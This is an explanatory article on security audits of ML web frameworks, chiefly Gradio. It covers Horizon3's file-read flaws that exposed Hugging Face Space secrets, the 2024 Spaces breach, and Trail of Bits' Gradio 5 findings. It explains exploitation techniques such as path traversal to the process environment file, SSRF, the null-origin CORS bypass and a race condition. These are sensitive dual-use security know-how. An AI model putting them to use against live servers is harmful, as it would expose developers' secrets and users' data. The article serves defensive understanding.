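# Security audits of machine-learning web frameworks and the risks to hosted models

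## What an ML web framework does and what an audit checks

An ML web framework is a software library or server that gives people access to machine-learning models, or to tools for managing them, through a web interface. The developer writes an ordinary Python function, and the framework supplies the web page, the server behind it and the code that carries data between the two. Gradio does this for models of any kind, Chainlit does it for chatbots, and MLflow is a server on which teams record and store the models they train. A hosted model is one that people reach over a network through such an application, wherever the application runs. Because every application built on a framework runs the same framework code, one mistake in that code can expose thousands of applications to attack. That is the main reason to pay outside specialists for a security audit, a systematic search of the code for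 flaws that an attacker could use.

For *Gradio*, Abid, Abdalla and colleagues (2019) interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers who worked with doctors, physicists and other specialists but had no easy way to let them try a model. The researchers wanted to send a link, ideally without uploading the model to a hosting server. So the first version of Gradio left the model on the developer's computer and opened an encrypted tunnel to it from a public address. In a pilot, one researcher set this up on a lab server in about ten minutes, and a cardiologist then used a browser to run the model on his own ultrasound images. This setup made the lab server a web service without the researcher having to deploy one separately.

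Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of models, bought Gradio in 2021. By October 2024 the framework had more than two million monthly users, according to Campus Technology's *Hugging Face Gradio 5 Offers AI-Powered App Creation and Enhanced Security* (2024), and developers had put over 470,000 Gradio applications on Hugging Face's platform. Gradio was then being installed a little over six million times a month. In August 2026 the download counter pepy.tech's *gradio* showed 16.6 million downloads in 30 days and 371 million in all, though an unknown share came from automated build systems. The most downloaded version over the preceding quarter was an old one, 4.19.0, with 10.8% of the total. It has a file-access flaw that Gradio fixed in 4.19.2, according to OSV's *PYSEC 2026 345* (2026).

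### One request through a small application

Take an application with two components, a text box for a name and a slider for a number, and a function that greets the person with that many exclamation marks. (A component is a ready-made interface element with code that runs on the server.) If the developer swaps the greeting function for an image generator, the path of a request stays the same:

1. The browser loads the page. The user types "Sylwia", sets the slider to 3 and presses the button.
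2. The browser sends both values, as a list in the order of the components, to an endpoint: an address on the server that leads to one particular function. The server answers with an event ID, which works like a cloakroom ticket.
3. Pre-processing converts each value into the type that the function expects. An uploaded picture, for example, becomes an array of numbers.
4. The developer's function runs. In a real application this is where the model does its work.
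5. Post-processing converts the result into something a browser can display. If the result is a file, Gradio copies it into a cache folder and produces a web address for it.
6. The browser presents the event ID and receives the result, in pieces if the function produces it in pieces.

The framework handles the two conversions, as Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited Gradio, explains in *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework*. The developer may never look at them. The developer writes the function that runs between them, which the framework's maintainers never see. A flaw can be in either the framework's code or the developer's, or in a wrong assumption that the developer or the maintainers make about the other's code.

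Users can make the same two requests without the web page. Gradio publishes instructions for making them from a command line, and the *Hub documentation* has similar instructions for the applications Hugging Face hosts. Any limits the page displays therefore apply only to people who use the page. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 4* describes how a security researcher tested this in Gradio 4. When she replaced the slider's number with the word "high", Gradio passed the word to the developer's function, which failed when Python tried to convert it to an integer. A drop-down list offering a cat, a dog and a bird accepted a turtle, and a checkbox accepted the number 123.

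Gradio 5 rejects values that are not among the choices in drop-down lists, radio buttons or checkbox groups. A text box still has to accept any text. It is safest for developers to assume that every value the function receives was sent by a stranger who bypassed the form.

Untrusted input also arrives in less visible places. A request can name a file by its web address, which the server then has to handle. A chatbot request can carry a session value, and Gradio treats all requests with the same value as one user's session, so a person who learned someone else's value could join that user's conversation. Post-processing is exposed too, because a function's output may contain what the user typed. Gradio's *Security and File Access* gives the example of a function that returns its text input unchanged to an output component that expects a file. Post-processing treats the text as a file path,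 so anyone can have Gradio copy a file from the application's folder into the cache, where every user of the application can open it.

Gradio limits the damage by copying a file that a function returns only if the file is in the folder from which the developer started the program, the system's temporary folder, or a folder the developer has explicitly allowed. It skips files in the starting folder whose names begin with a full stop, since these often hold passwords or settings. Gradio advises developers to start the program from the application's own folder, because starting it from a folder higher up also exposes unrelated work stored there.

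### Where the application runs

By default, a Gradio server listens only on an address that other machines cannot reach, and sharing is off, according to Gradio's *Environment Variables*. An application on the developer's machine therefore serves only the developer. That machine also holds the developer's documents, access keys and source code. But the developer's browser can reach the local server, and a weak cross-origin policy lets other websites the developer visits reach it through the browser.

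On a developer's own server, a single setting makes Gradio accept connections from any address. Who can connect then depends on the firewall and on whether the developer has switched on a login. This server holds more of other people's data: uploaded files, chats in progress, and a cache of up to 2,000 recent results from all users. If it is a rented cloud machine, it can usually also obtain credentials for the owner's cloud account. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers stole such credentials through MLflow servers in August 2026. Some optional features add further risk. Gradio's "Vibe" mode, an in-browser chat for editing the application, lets anyone who can reach the page change files and run code on the host, as Gradio's documentation warns.

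A share link gives the developer's own machine a public address. The code and model stay on that machine, and a server run by Gradio relays the traffic. More than 5,000 applications are online this way at any given time, according to Gradio's *Share Links and Share Servers*. This is the hardest of the four arrangements to protect, because anyone on the internet could reach the application, and the machine running it may be a personal laptop that holds the developer's other files. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* states that the links are public and that a notebook on Google Colab creates one automatically. Users also have to trust the relay server with what they upload.

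A Space is an application hosted on Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face now counts two million Spaces, including those not built with Gradio. A Space runs on Hugging Face's hardware, so the developer's personal files are out of reach unless the developer uploads them. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* distinguishes three levels of access. Anyone can use a public Space and read its source code. Only the owner and collaborators can open a private Space. Anyone can use a protected Space, but its source code is hidden.

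A Space does hold secrets, which are the passwords, tokens and keys that the application needs and users must not see. The owner enters them on a settings page that never shows them again. Hugging Face then passes them to the running application as environment variables, which any code inside the application can read. The settings page therefore hides secrets from people who browse the site but does not protect them from a flaw that lets a visitor run code in the application. The platform also restricts outgoing connections to three ports, but these include the two that ordinary web traffic uses.

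### Seven kinds of flaw

Path traversal lets a user access files outside the folder that a server is supposed to expose. Suppose an application serves holiday pictures from one folder, and its owner keeps a diary in the folder next to it. A visitor requests a "picture" whose name leads up one level and into the diary's folder, and the server sends the diary. To fix this, the developer makes the server work out the requested file's full location first and refuse anything outside the permitted folder.

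In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker picks an address and the server sends a web request to it. For example, an application that fetches a picture from any link might fetch the status page of an office printer, which outsiders cannot open directly but the server can because it is on the office network. On a cloud machine, the likely target is the cloud metadata service, an internal address that provides temporary credentials. The server needs to check where an address leads, including after any redirection, and refuse internal destinations.

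A server's cross-origin (CORS) policy specifies which other websites may read its responses through a browser. By default, the browser blocks a script on one site from reading another site's responses. If a translation service allows every site to read its responses, a recipe website open in another tab can request the user's past translations and read them, because the browser may attach the user's login to the request. The service can prevent this by allowing only a short list of trusted sites. This is harder for Gradio because developers like to embed its applications in other pages, and Trail of Bits thought it unrealistic to expect them to write such a policy themselves.

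Cross-site scripting (XSS) runs an attacker's script in a user's browser as if the trusted site had sent it. For example, an attacker might upload a web page where the application expects a photograph. If another user opens that page from the application's own address, the script in it could read that user's chats. Servers prevent this by restricting file types or by telling the browser to download such files instead of displaying them.

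Missing authentication, the simplest of the seven, means that the server performs an action without checking who requested it. A page may hide its "delete all results" button from guests while the endpoint behind it accepts requests from anyone. The server has to make the check, because a guest can send the request without the button, just as the GitHub researcher could bypass the slider's limits.

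Command injection makes the operating system run a user's input as a command. GitHub's example, simplified from a flaw in a real project, is a tool that writes captions for a folder of images. The tool inserts the folder's name into a text command and has the system execute it. A name with the right punctuation can end the intended command and begin another, such as one that prints the date. An attacker could also inject a command through the tool's checkbox for detailed logs, because Gradio 4 accepted text as a checkbox's value. A developer can avoid the problem by passing the program and its arguments separately, so that the system never reads the user's text as a command.

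Race conditions are flaws that depend on timing. If an application keeps "the latest upload" in one place for all users, and two people upload a picture within the same second, the first may receive an edited version of the second person's picture. Each request works when tested alone, so ordinary testing easily misses these flaws. Developers can remove them by keeping each user's data separate or by making one request finish before the next can access the shared data.

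### How an audit proceeds

An audit begins by setting its scope, which covers the code, version and servers the auditors will examine and how long they will spend. Next comes a threat model, which describes who might attack, from what position and what they would gain. Gradio has no single use, and a flaw may be harmless in one situation and serious in another. Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* (2024) lists four situations that Trail of Bits considered: applications on a local machine, applications on Spaces or other servers, applications behind share links, and the automated process that builds and releases Gradio itself.

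The auditors then turn the threat model into questions, such as whether an outsider can read any file on the server or get past the login. They read the code with these questions in mind, often working backwards from a dangerous operation, such as opening a file or running a command, to see whether a user's input can reach it. At the same time, they run the software, send it unexpected values, and confirm that suspected flaws can be exploited. They automate some of this testing by fuzzing, which means feeding a function many malformed inputs until something breaks.

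Each confirmed problem becomes a finding, a numbered issue in the report with an explanation, a severity rating and a recommended repair. Trail of Bits also rates difficulty, or how hard the problem is to exploit. The firm gave low severity and difficulty ratings to the drop-down list that accepted any value, because the flaw did little harm by itself and was easy to exploit. Those ratings are fair for the framework alone, but in an application that passes the chosen value to the operating system, the same flaw could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Auditors rating the framework cannot know what each developer will do with the value.

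After the developers fix the problems that the auditors reported, the auditors check the repairs in a fix review. This review matters because a repair can block the one example in the report without correcting the underlying mistake. Even a complete fix review covers only the issues that the auditors found in the version they examined. When Hugging Face published the audit results for Gradio 5, it wrote that nobody can prove the absence of vulnerabilities.

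In a bug bounty, an organisation offers to pay anyone who reports a genuine flaw. Unlike an audit, it has no end date and no fixed team. It can draw in many more people, but they choose where to look, and nobody is obliged to read the tedious parts of the code. For some years before its audit, the Gradio team patched flaws as people reported them. The weakness of this approach is that a repair can't start until someone has found the flaw and chosen to report it.

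Automated scans are cheaper still, and developers can repeat them after every change to the code. One common type is static analysis, which searches source code for flaws without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's tool, traces untrusted input through the code and raises an alert if the input can reach an operation that could do harm without first being made safe. The tool needs a description of where input enters, so the GitHub researcher first worked out by hand which parts of a Gradio application receive user input and described them for CodeQL. The scans then led her to 11 vulnerabilities in projects built on Gradio. Other scanners probe running servers from outside, mostly for known flaws. Neither type is likely to detect that a feature is unsafe if it works as its author intended.

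### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Once a flaw becomes public, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that people discussing or repairing it can identify it unambiguously. The number contains a year and a serial number but does not indicate severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

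Gradio lets developers block particular files, but before CVE-2025-23042 was fixed, its check was case-sensitive, while file names on Windows and macOS normally are not. A user could therefore reach a blocked file by changing the case of its name. OSV's *PYSEC 2025 118* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5. The score reflects that an attacker can exploit it over the network without special conditions, an account or help from another user. It also reflects high harm to confidentiality and none to integrity (the attacker changes nothing) or availability (the application keeps running).

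Each judgement corresponds to a fixed number. The four about the attack give an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable software, the impact is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. High harm counts as 0.56, low harm as 0.22 and none as 0. Here only C is above zero, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The sum is 7.48, which the system rounds up to 7.5.

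Another Gradio flaw let users read files that the developer had blocked, but only on Windows. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 1418* (2026) gives it a score of 5.3, which is medium. The scorer made the same judgements as for the previous flaw, except that they rated the harm to confidentiality as low, which reduces the impact to 1.41. The arithmetic is exact in both cases, but the gap of more than two points comes from the scorer's judgement of how much a blocked file is likely to matter, which depends on what a given developer keeps in it. The base score also doesn't reflect how many servers run the vulnerable version or whether anyone is attacking them.

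## Old Gradio versions and the secrets in Hugging Face Spaces

In December 2023 the security firm Horizon3.ai reported two flaws in Gradio that let strangers read files on the machine running an application. Gradio's developers fixed the first within three days and the second within seven. Nearly six months later, Horizon3 retested both flaws on a Space it had set up for the original report, and they still worked. Naveen Sunkavally of Horizon3 describes the findings in *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face*, which Security Boulevard reprinted from the firm.

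The flaws affected applications on Spaces, on developers' own servers and behind share links. An attacker needed no account to exploit them, according to *H3-2024-0031*, Horizon3's catalogue entry for Gradio's file-reading flaws. Both flaws have a CVSS score of 7.5, based on the same component ratings as the case-sensitivity flaw in the previous section.

### A check that failed for subfolders

Gradio keeps uploaded files in a temporary folder, and its file endpoint sends files from that folder to users. In versions 4.0 to 4.10, the endpoint checked that a requested file was inside the folder, but the check did not account for subfolders (CVE-2023-51449).

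Suppose a server has a folder called "gallery". It contains the temporary folder, "pickup", and a private file, "accounts". A visitor uploads a picture, and Gradio creates the subfolder "visit-17" inside "pickup" to hold it. The visitor then requests a file by a path that goes into the new subfolder, up two levels and on to the private file:

| Step in the path | Location after the step |
|---|---|
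| pickup | gallery/pickup |
| visit-17 | gallery/pickup/visit-17 |
| up one level | gallery/pickup |
| up one level | gallery |
| accounts | gallery/accounts |

The path starts in the permitted folder and ends outside it. The flawed check accepted such paths, and the server sent the file. The upload came first because Linux follows a path one folder at a time and returns an error if a folder on the way does not exist.

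The usual fix for path traversal also works here. The server follows all five steps to "gallery/accounts" before comparing that location with "gallery/pickup". The resolved path has no upward steps left, so it cannot lead elsewhere after the check. The server also has to compare the paths folder by folder, because "gallery/pickup-old" begins with the same letters as "gallery/pickup" but is a different folder.

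MITRE's *CWE-22*, the entry for path traversal in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends the same order. It adds that the server should decode the path first, because an attacker can encode an upward step (Horizon3 found that this worked on Gradio too). Deleting the upward steps from a path is less safe, because the characters on either side of a deleted step can join to form another one.

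Someone testing the application in a browser would probably have missed the flaw. According to Gradio's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-6QM2-WPXQ-7QH2* (2023), typing an ordinary address into a browser did not trigger it, but using a command-line tool that sent the path unaltered did. The attacker also had to know the file's location, which is a weak obstacle on Linux because many sensitive files are in the same place on every machine.

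Gradio's developers had already fixed this problem once, in version 3.34.0 in June 2023. CVE Program's *Unfiltered paths in gradio* (2023) describes the flaw, CVE-2023-34239, in which Gradio did not properly restrict users' access to files. The developers then rewrote much of the framework for version 4.0, and the flaw came back. Horizon3 found that the same attack worked on 4.10 and on versions before 3.33. The developers would probably have caught the mistake if they had tested each new version against the old attack and kept that test through the rewrite. Gradio's *Security* page lists an even earlier file-access flaw, from December 2021.

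The two official scores show that a flaw's mechanism only loosely determines its severity rating. The scorer of CVE-2023-34239 rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low for all three. By the formula in the previous section, that gives an impact of 3.37 and a total of 7.3. For the version 4 flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2023-249* (2023) lists high harm to confidentiality and none to the other two, for a total of 7.5. The totals are close, but someone who read only the older flaw's ratings would have expected it to reveal little.

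Gradio released its fix in version 4.11.0 on 20 December 2023, but until version 5.0 attackers could still bypass its folder check by using ".." (parent directory) sequences in file paths, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-47164* (2024).

### An endpoint that ran any method

The second flaw, CVE-2024-1561, was in the endpoint that some Gradio components use to request data from the server, and it did not depend on a misleading path. A component for browsing folders, for example, uses the endpoint to list a folder's contents while the user is working. The browser names a component and one of its methods (a function belonging to the component), and the server runs that method with whatever values the browser supplies.

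Gradio's code marks the methods that a browser may call. Before version 4.13, the endpoint did not properly check this mark, according to the flaw's duplicate record at Vulners. Users could therefore call methods meant only for Gradio's internal use. From version 4.3 onwards, every component had one such method that copied a file into the temporary folder, as post-processing does with result files.

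In the gallery example, the visitor would ask any component to copy "accounts" into "pickup" and then download the copy through the file endpoint. The file endpoint would allow the download because the copy was in the permitted folder. Versions 4.11 and 4.12 fixed the first flaw but still let strangers read files this way. To fix the second flaw, the endpoint that calls component methods has to refuse any method without the mark, whatever values come with it.

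Versions 3.47 to 3.50.2 had a similar copying method on most components. They also had a second method that fetched any web address and stored the response in the temporary folder. An attacker could use the second method for server-side request forgery and read the full response.

Horizon3's tests give the following picture of the three flaws by version:

| Gradio version | What an attacker could use |
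|---|---|
| Before 3.33 | The path flaw of June 2023 |
| 3.47 to 3.50.2 | Internal methods that copied files and fetched web addresses |
| 4.0 to 4.2 | The path flaw again, and internal methods with varying effects |
| 4.3 to 4.10 | The path flaw and the copying method |
| 4.11 and 4.12 | The copying method |

Many developers had stayed on version 3.50.2, the last release of Gradio 3, because the rewrite made moving to version 4 a lot of work. To get the fix, they had to adapt their applications to the new major version, while developers on 4.12 needed only the next release.

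Public information about the second flaw was also slow to appear and inconsistent. Horizon3 reported the flaw on 20 December 2023, and the developers merged a fix on 27 December. The next day another researcher reported the same flaw through Huntr, a bug-bounty platform. Huntr published the CVE number in April 2024, more than three months after the fix. In May MITRE assigned a second number at Horizon3's request, and Horizon3 then asked MITRE to reject it as a duplicate.

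Developers could learn little about the two flaws from Gradio's own announcements. Gradio's *Changelog* describes the repairs as "Prevent file traversals" and "Component Server fix", and lists both under new features. Gradio's security advisories page had an entry for the first flaw but, as of May 2024, none for the second.

Automated tools also had trouble detecting the second flaw, because the databases disagree about which versions it affects. GCVE's *CVE-2024-1561* (2024) includes an official description that lists all versions before 4.13.0 as affected, but also data from the US National Vulnerability Database that list only 4.12.0. A scanner relying on the US data would have missed the flaw in version 4.10, where Horizon3 demonstrated it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1415* (2026) shows that the Python community's advisory database had no entry of its own for the flaw until July 2026.

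### From reading files to stealing secrets

The environment variables that hold a Space's secrets are named values the operating system gives a program when it starts. Linux also presents each running program's environment variables as a file, which it generates when a program opens it instead of storing it on disk. A program can open its own file at the same path on every Linux machine.

Both flaws let an attacker read files through the Gradio server. An attacker who requested the file containing the server's environment variables received the secrets stored in them. The attacker did not have to guess the file's name, and there was no encryption to break because the application needs the secrets in readable form.

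Horizon3 demonstrated this on 18 December 2023 using a test Space it had created with a made-up secret. The response listed the secret's name and value in plain text, alongside routine settings such as the Space's name, its two processor cores and its 16 GB of memory.

The harm from a stolen secret depends on what it gives access to. A thief with a key to a paid model service can run up charges on the owner's account. A thief with a Hugging Face token that has write permission could replace a model that other people download, spreading the damage well beyond the Space that leaked the token. The official scores record no harm to integrity because the flaws themselves allowed only reading, but the scores do not include what an attacker can do next with a stolen key.

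On a developer's own server or laptop, the same flaws exposed any file that Gradio had permission to read, which could include the model's own files.

### The Space that still ran version 4.10

On Friday 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced a suspected leak of secrets from Spaces. Horizon3 remembered its December reports and restarted its test Space two days later. The Space was still running Gradio 4.10, and an attacker could still extract its secrets through either flaw. Horizon3 then checked the Gradio versions of other people's Spaces and found that "a substantial portion" were out of date. The problem was therefore not limited to its own test Space, but Horizon3 gave no figure for how many others were outdated.

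A Space's settings file names the Gradio version it uses, which generally stays the same until the author changes it. This is sensible because an application written for one version may stop working on another, and many authors do not maintain their demonstrations after publishing them. But it also means that a fix to Gradio protects a Space only if its author updates the version. Horizon3 had created its Space two days before version 4.11.0 came out, and the platform did not update it to the fixed version.

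Hugging Face chose three measures that left the applications as they were, and put them in place within a week of Horizon3's report on 2 June. It could have forced upgrades instead, but that would have broken some applications. The change from Gradio 4.10 to 4.13 was fairly small, but forcing a Space on 3.50.2 to move to version 4 could easily have taken the application offline.

Hugging Face added rules to its web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach an application and blocks those that resemble known attacks. The rules covered the three flaws described here and three other file-reading flaws, CVE-2024-0964, CVE-2024-1728 and CVE-2024-4941. Horizon3 tried different ways past the firewall, and Hugging Face tightened the rules in response. On 7 June Hugging Face also emailed the owners of outdated Spaces, and it began recommending an upgrade in the Spaces interface.

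Horizon3 welcomed the quick response but warned owners not to rely on the firewall. It thought the rules would at best stop unskilled attackers using ready-made tools, and that someone would eventually find a way around them. MITRE is a little more favourable, rating application firewalls as moderately effective against path traversal and recommending them as an emergency measure when the code belongs to a third party and cannot be fixed. Hugging Face was in roughly that position, since it ran the Spaces but other people had written the applications.

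MITRE also explains how such a filter can fail. It may interpret a request differently from the application, so an attacker can send a malformed request that looks harmless to the filter but still works on the application. It may also fail to inspect every part of a request where a file name can appear. Hugging Face's rules protected only Spaces, so they did not help a developer who ran version 4.10 on a rented server.

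### The breach of May 2024

Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) states that earlier that week the company had detected unauthorised access to the Spaces platform "specifically related to Spaces secrets". The company suspected that someone had accessed some of these secrets. It revoked a number of Hugging Face tokens among them, emailed the tokens' owners, and advised all users to replace their keys and tokens. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities.

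Hugging Face did not give a cause or say how many users were affected. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reported that the number remained unconfirmed, and TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* described the scope as unknown.

The public evidence does not establish whether the Gradio flaws played any part, and Horizon3 wrote that it had no idea. The flaws were available to an attacker. The record that GCVE reproduces shows that by 13 May 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted a public demonstration of CVE-2024-1561 and judged that attackers could automate attacks that used it. But Hugging Face described access to its platform, and most of the improvements it announced were to the platform's own infrastructure. This fits an intrusion into the platform at least as well as attacks on individual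 applications.

Some of those improvements would have reduced the damage from either kind of attack. Hugging Face had made fine-grained tokens the default. Owners can restrict these to particular tasks, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. The company also abolished tokens belonging to whole organisations, which made it easier to trace who had used a token, and expanded its system for detecting and cancelling leaked tokens.

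Hugging Face also introduced a key management service for the secrets, which controls the encryption keys that protect stored data. This helps if an intruder reaches the stored secrets, but it does little against a file-reading flaw in an application, because the secrets have to be readable when the application runs. Replacing a stolen secret also does little while the Space runs a vulnerable version of Gradio, because the attacker can read the new one. Owners therefore need to upgrade Gradio before replacing their secrets.

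### Old versions since 2024

Hugging Face still passes secrets to a running Space as environment variables, so any flaw that lets a visitor read arbitrary files puts those secrets at risk. In January 2025, a Space's page could show the notice "A newer version of the Gradio SDK is available" while the Space kept running the old version. Horizon3 suggested that owners who cannot upgrade either require a login or keep no secrets in the Space.

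Upgrading to Gradio 4.13 fixes the two flaws from December 2023 but leaves an app vulnerable to CVE-2024-1728, which also lets users read files, according to OSV. Gradio fixed that flaw in 4.19.2. Hugging Face later hired Trail of Bits to audit version 5, and the newest release in November 2026 was 6.32.0.

Attackers still try to exploit the old flaws. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, runs decoy servers that record attempted attacks. GCVE's record shows attempts to use CVE-2024-1561 on these servers from September 2024 to August 2026, with ten connections on 22 August. A later version of the record shows 25 on 6 September 2026. These numbers are small, and a connection to a decoy proves only that someone attempted an attack. KEVIntel, another feed in the record, lists the flaw as successfully exploited, with 70% confidence, based on a public report. CISA had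 not added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by late August 2026, more than two and a half years after the fix.

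## The audit of Gradio 5: method and server flaws

In July 2024, soon after the breach of the Spaces platform, Trail of Bits audited the code of the forthcoming Gradio 5. Hugging Face, which commissioned the audit, said that Gradio's growing popularity had made security more important, and that it wanted a "preemptive" search for flaws instead of waiting for outsiders to report them. Trail of Bits had already examined Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for storing models, in 2023.

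Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) lists 27 issues: 8 of high severity, 1 medium, 11 low, 6 informational and 1 undetermined. Six of the high-severity issues were in the Gradio server, which runs behind every Gradio application, and the other two were in the service that provides share links. Hugging Face released Gradio 5 on 9 October 2024, after the auditors had checked the fixes.

### Scope, effort and questions

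The auditors split the work into two main parts, the server and the sharing service, and also looked at how Gradio's developers build and release the software. The code was in Python, JavaScript and Go.

Trail of Bits lists four weeks of effort for the audit, while Gradio's team praised the auditors for what they had achieved "within 2 weeks". The figures probably measure different things, since Trail of Bits' *Application security assessment* (2025) counts four engineer-weeks, each equal to one person's work for a week. Two auditors would complete four engineer-weeks in two weeks, though neither company states how many people took part.

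For the server, Trail of Bits started from five main questions. The findings answer them as follows:

| Question | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker take any file from the server? | Yes, in some simple applications (finding 16) |
| Can an attacker upload files to any location? | Only one folder above the intended one (finding 7) |
| Can an attacker send requests into the internal network? | Yes (finding 3) |
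| Can crafted input make the server run code or give up files? | Files, yes (finding 16); no high-severity server finding involved running code on the server |
| Can an attacker get past the login? | Yes, through a logged-in user's browser (findings 1, 2 and 10) |

Trail of Bits lists six tools alongside the audit. Besides CodeQL, they include Semgrep, which searches source code for patterns that the tester describes. Burp Suite sits between the browser and the server and lets a tester change requests to bypass limits set by the page. Regexploit looks for text-matching rules that an attacker could slow almost to a halt with the right input. weAudit helps auditors take notes on code, and SARIF Explorer helps them sort through scanners' alerts. The auditors also wrote fuzz tests, which found real issues.

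### A logged-in user visits a hostile page

Ines runs a password-protected application on her laptop to transcribe interviews. When she logs in, the server gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser sends with later requests to identify her. In another tab, she opens a website that offers free fonts. Its owner has added a script that looks for Gradio servers on visitors' machines.

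The owner of the fonts site cannot connect to Ines's server directly, because the server accepts connections only from the laptop itself. But the script runs in her browser, which is on the laptop, and has the browser send a request to the transcription application. The browser attaches her cookie and an origin header, which names the website the script came from.

Gradio had a check for this situation. Any website could once make a visitor's browser upload many large files to a Gradio application on the visitor's own machine, as GitLab's *CVE-2024-1727* (2024) describes. The Gradio developer abidlabs fixed this in February 2024 with *Tighten CORS rules* (2024). After the fix, if a request to the local machine had an origin header, that header also had to name the local machine. The fonts site failed that test, so the server should have refused the request.

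The server did not check the request's origin, because it skipped that check whenever a request came with a cookie. This was finding 1, which GitHub's *ghsa-3c67-5hwx-f6wx* (2024) covers. The script could therefore upload files to the application, read Ines's data and steal her login token. Trail of Bits warned that an attacker could take over a victim's account this way. If Ines had never set a password, her browser would normally have had no cookie to send, and the server would have checked the origin.

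Gradio 4.44.0 fixed the flaw by checking every request, with or without a cookie, but a hostile site could still bypass the check. It could send the request from a script in a sandboxed frame, a smaller page that the browser isolates from the page around it. The browser gives the origin of such a request as "null" instead of naming the site. Gradio's list of names for the local machine included "null", as GitHub's *ghsa-89v2-pqfv-c5r9* (2024) explains, so the server treated the request as local (finding 2). The entry may have been there for convenience, since browsers also send "null" for a page that a developer opens from a file on their own disk.

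Ines would have stayed exposed until she installed version 5.0, which no longer accepted "null", or removed the entry from Gradio's code herself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1423* (2026) describes another bypass of the check, of low severity, in versions up to 5.29.1.

### A server that fetches any address

Finding 3 was a server-side request forgery flaw in the endpoint that receives users' inputs. Someone using a video component usually uploads a file, but a request can contain a web address instead. Gradio then downloads whatever is at that address and stores a copy. Before version 5.0, it did not adequately check where the address led, according to GitHub's *ghsa-576c-3j53-r9jj* (2024).

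Suppose a company runs such an application on an office server and lets customers use it. An attacker submits the address of the internal staff directory as their "video". The attacker cannot open the directory, but the server can, so it downloads the page and saves a copy, which the attacker then reads. Trail of Bits found that an attacker could read the whole response this way but could only make the server send GET requests, the type a browser uses to open a page. The attacker therefore probably could not edit the directory.

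An attacker could exploit the flaw without an account, but only if the application had a component that fetches URLs. GitHub gives the video component as an example. The flaw also let attackers place files of their choice on the server, because Gradio stored what it downloaded.

Finding 3 closely resembles a flaw that someone had already reported in version 4.21.0. GitLab's *CVE-2024-4325* (2024) dates the earlier report to 6 June 2024, the month before the audit. The two descriptions compare as follows:

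| | Earlier report | Finding 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | The one that receives users' inputs | The same |
| Value that the attacker controls | The file's path, given as a web address | The same |
| Function that fetches the address | save_url_to_cache | async_save_url_to_cache |
| Affected versions | Up to 4.36.0 | All before 5.0.0 |

The "async" in the second name indicates a version of the function that lets the server do other work while it waits for a download, so Finding 3 was very probably the same weakness. Either an earlier repair was incomplete, or the developers carried the mistake over when they changed the function.

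The difference in affected versions is weak evidence against this. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1413* (2026) lists 4.36.0 as the last affected version but lists no fixed version, so 4.36.0 may have been the newest release when someone wrote the record. A developer who relied on the record could have upgraded to 4.37.1 and wrongly believed the problem was gone.

Gradio had dealt with server-side request forgery before. Horizon3 had found that some 3.x versions would fetch any address, and a Gradio advisory from December 2023 mentions the same type of flaw in the file endpoint. Fixing each vulnerable place separately left others open. A more reliable approach is to send every outgoing request through one function that blocks internal destinations.

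Developers unable to upgrade could accept addresses only from a short list of trusted sites. This is stricter than blocking internal addresses, and it suits an application whose videos all come from one archive. It could hardly be Gradio's default, because the sites users need vary by application and cannot be known in advance.

### Uploaded files that run scripts

Gradio accepted uploads of any file type and served them from the application's own address (finding 10). This allowed cross-site scripting through an uploaded web page containing a script, as described earlier. An attacker could also use an SVG file, which is an image but is written as text and can contain scripts, so a rule that allows all images may not block it.

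The origin check from February did not help here. It compares the website a request comes from with the server that receives it, and in this case they are the same.

OSV's *GHSA-gvv6-33j7-884g* (2024) lists the flaw as affecting any Gradio server that allows file uploads. Its severity score assumes that the attacker has an account and that the victim opens the file, but the victim may not have to open it deliberately. In the scenario Trail of Bits describes, a logged-in victim visits the attacker's website, which could send the browser to the uploaded file. The attacker could then take over the victim's account.

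Gradio fixed the flaw in version 5.0. Developers who stayed on an older version could restrict uploads to harmless types, but they had to enforce the restriction on the server and not only in the page's file picker. They also had to deal with finding 3, because an attacker could give the server the address of a hostile file instead of uploading it.

### A race over the server's address

Finding 13 was a race condition in the function that put the server's address into the settings sent with a Gradio page, according to GitHub's *GHSA-XH2X-3MRM-FWQM* (2024). The page needs this address to send the user's inputs to the server. The developer can't always enter it in advance because the same application may run on a laptop, behind a share link or on a Space.

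The mistake was that requests from different people could affect the same settings. Suppose Piotr opens a chatbot at the moment an attacker sends a request designed to change the address:

| Step | What happens | Address in the settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Piotr asks for the page, and the server enters its address | The chatbot's server |
| 2 | The attacker's request changes the address | The attacker's server |
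| 3 | The server sends Piotr the page and settings | The attacker's server |

Piotr's browser shows the correct web address because the page came from the chatbot's server. But his messages, uploaded files and possibly his password go to the attacker. The attacker could forward them to the real chatbot and return its answers, so Piotr would have little reason to suspect anything.

If step 2 comes slightly too early or too late, the attack on Piotr fails, but the attacker can keep sending requests until one arrives at the right moment. A popular application gives them more chances. The attacker does not need an account. Piotr does not have to visit a hostile site or open a suspicious file, so he could not have avoided the attack by being careful.

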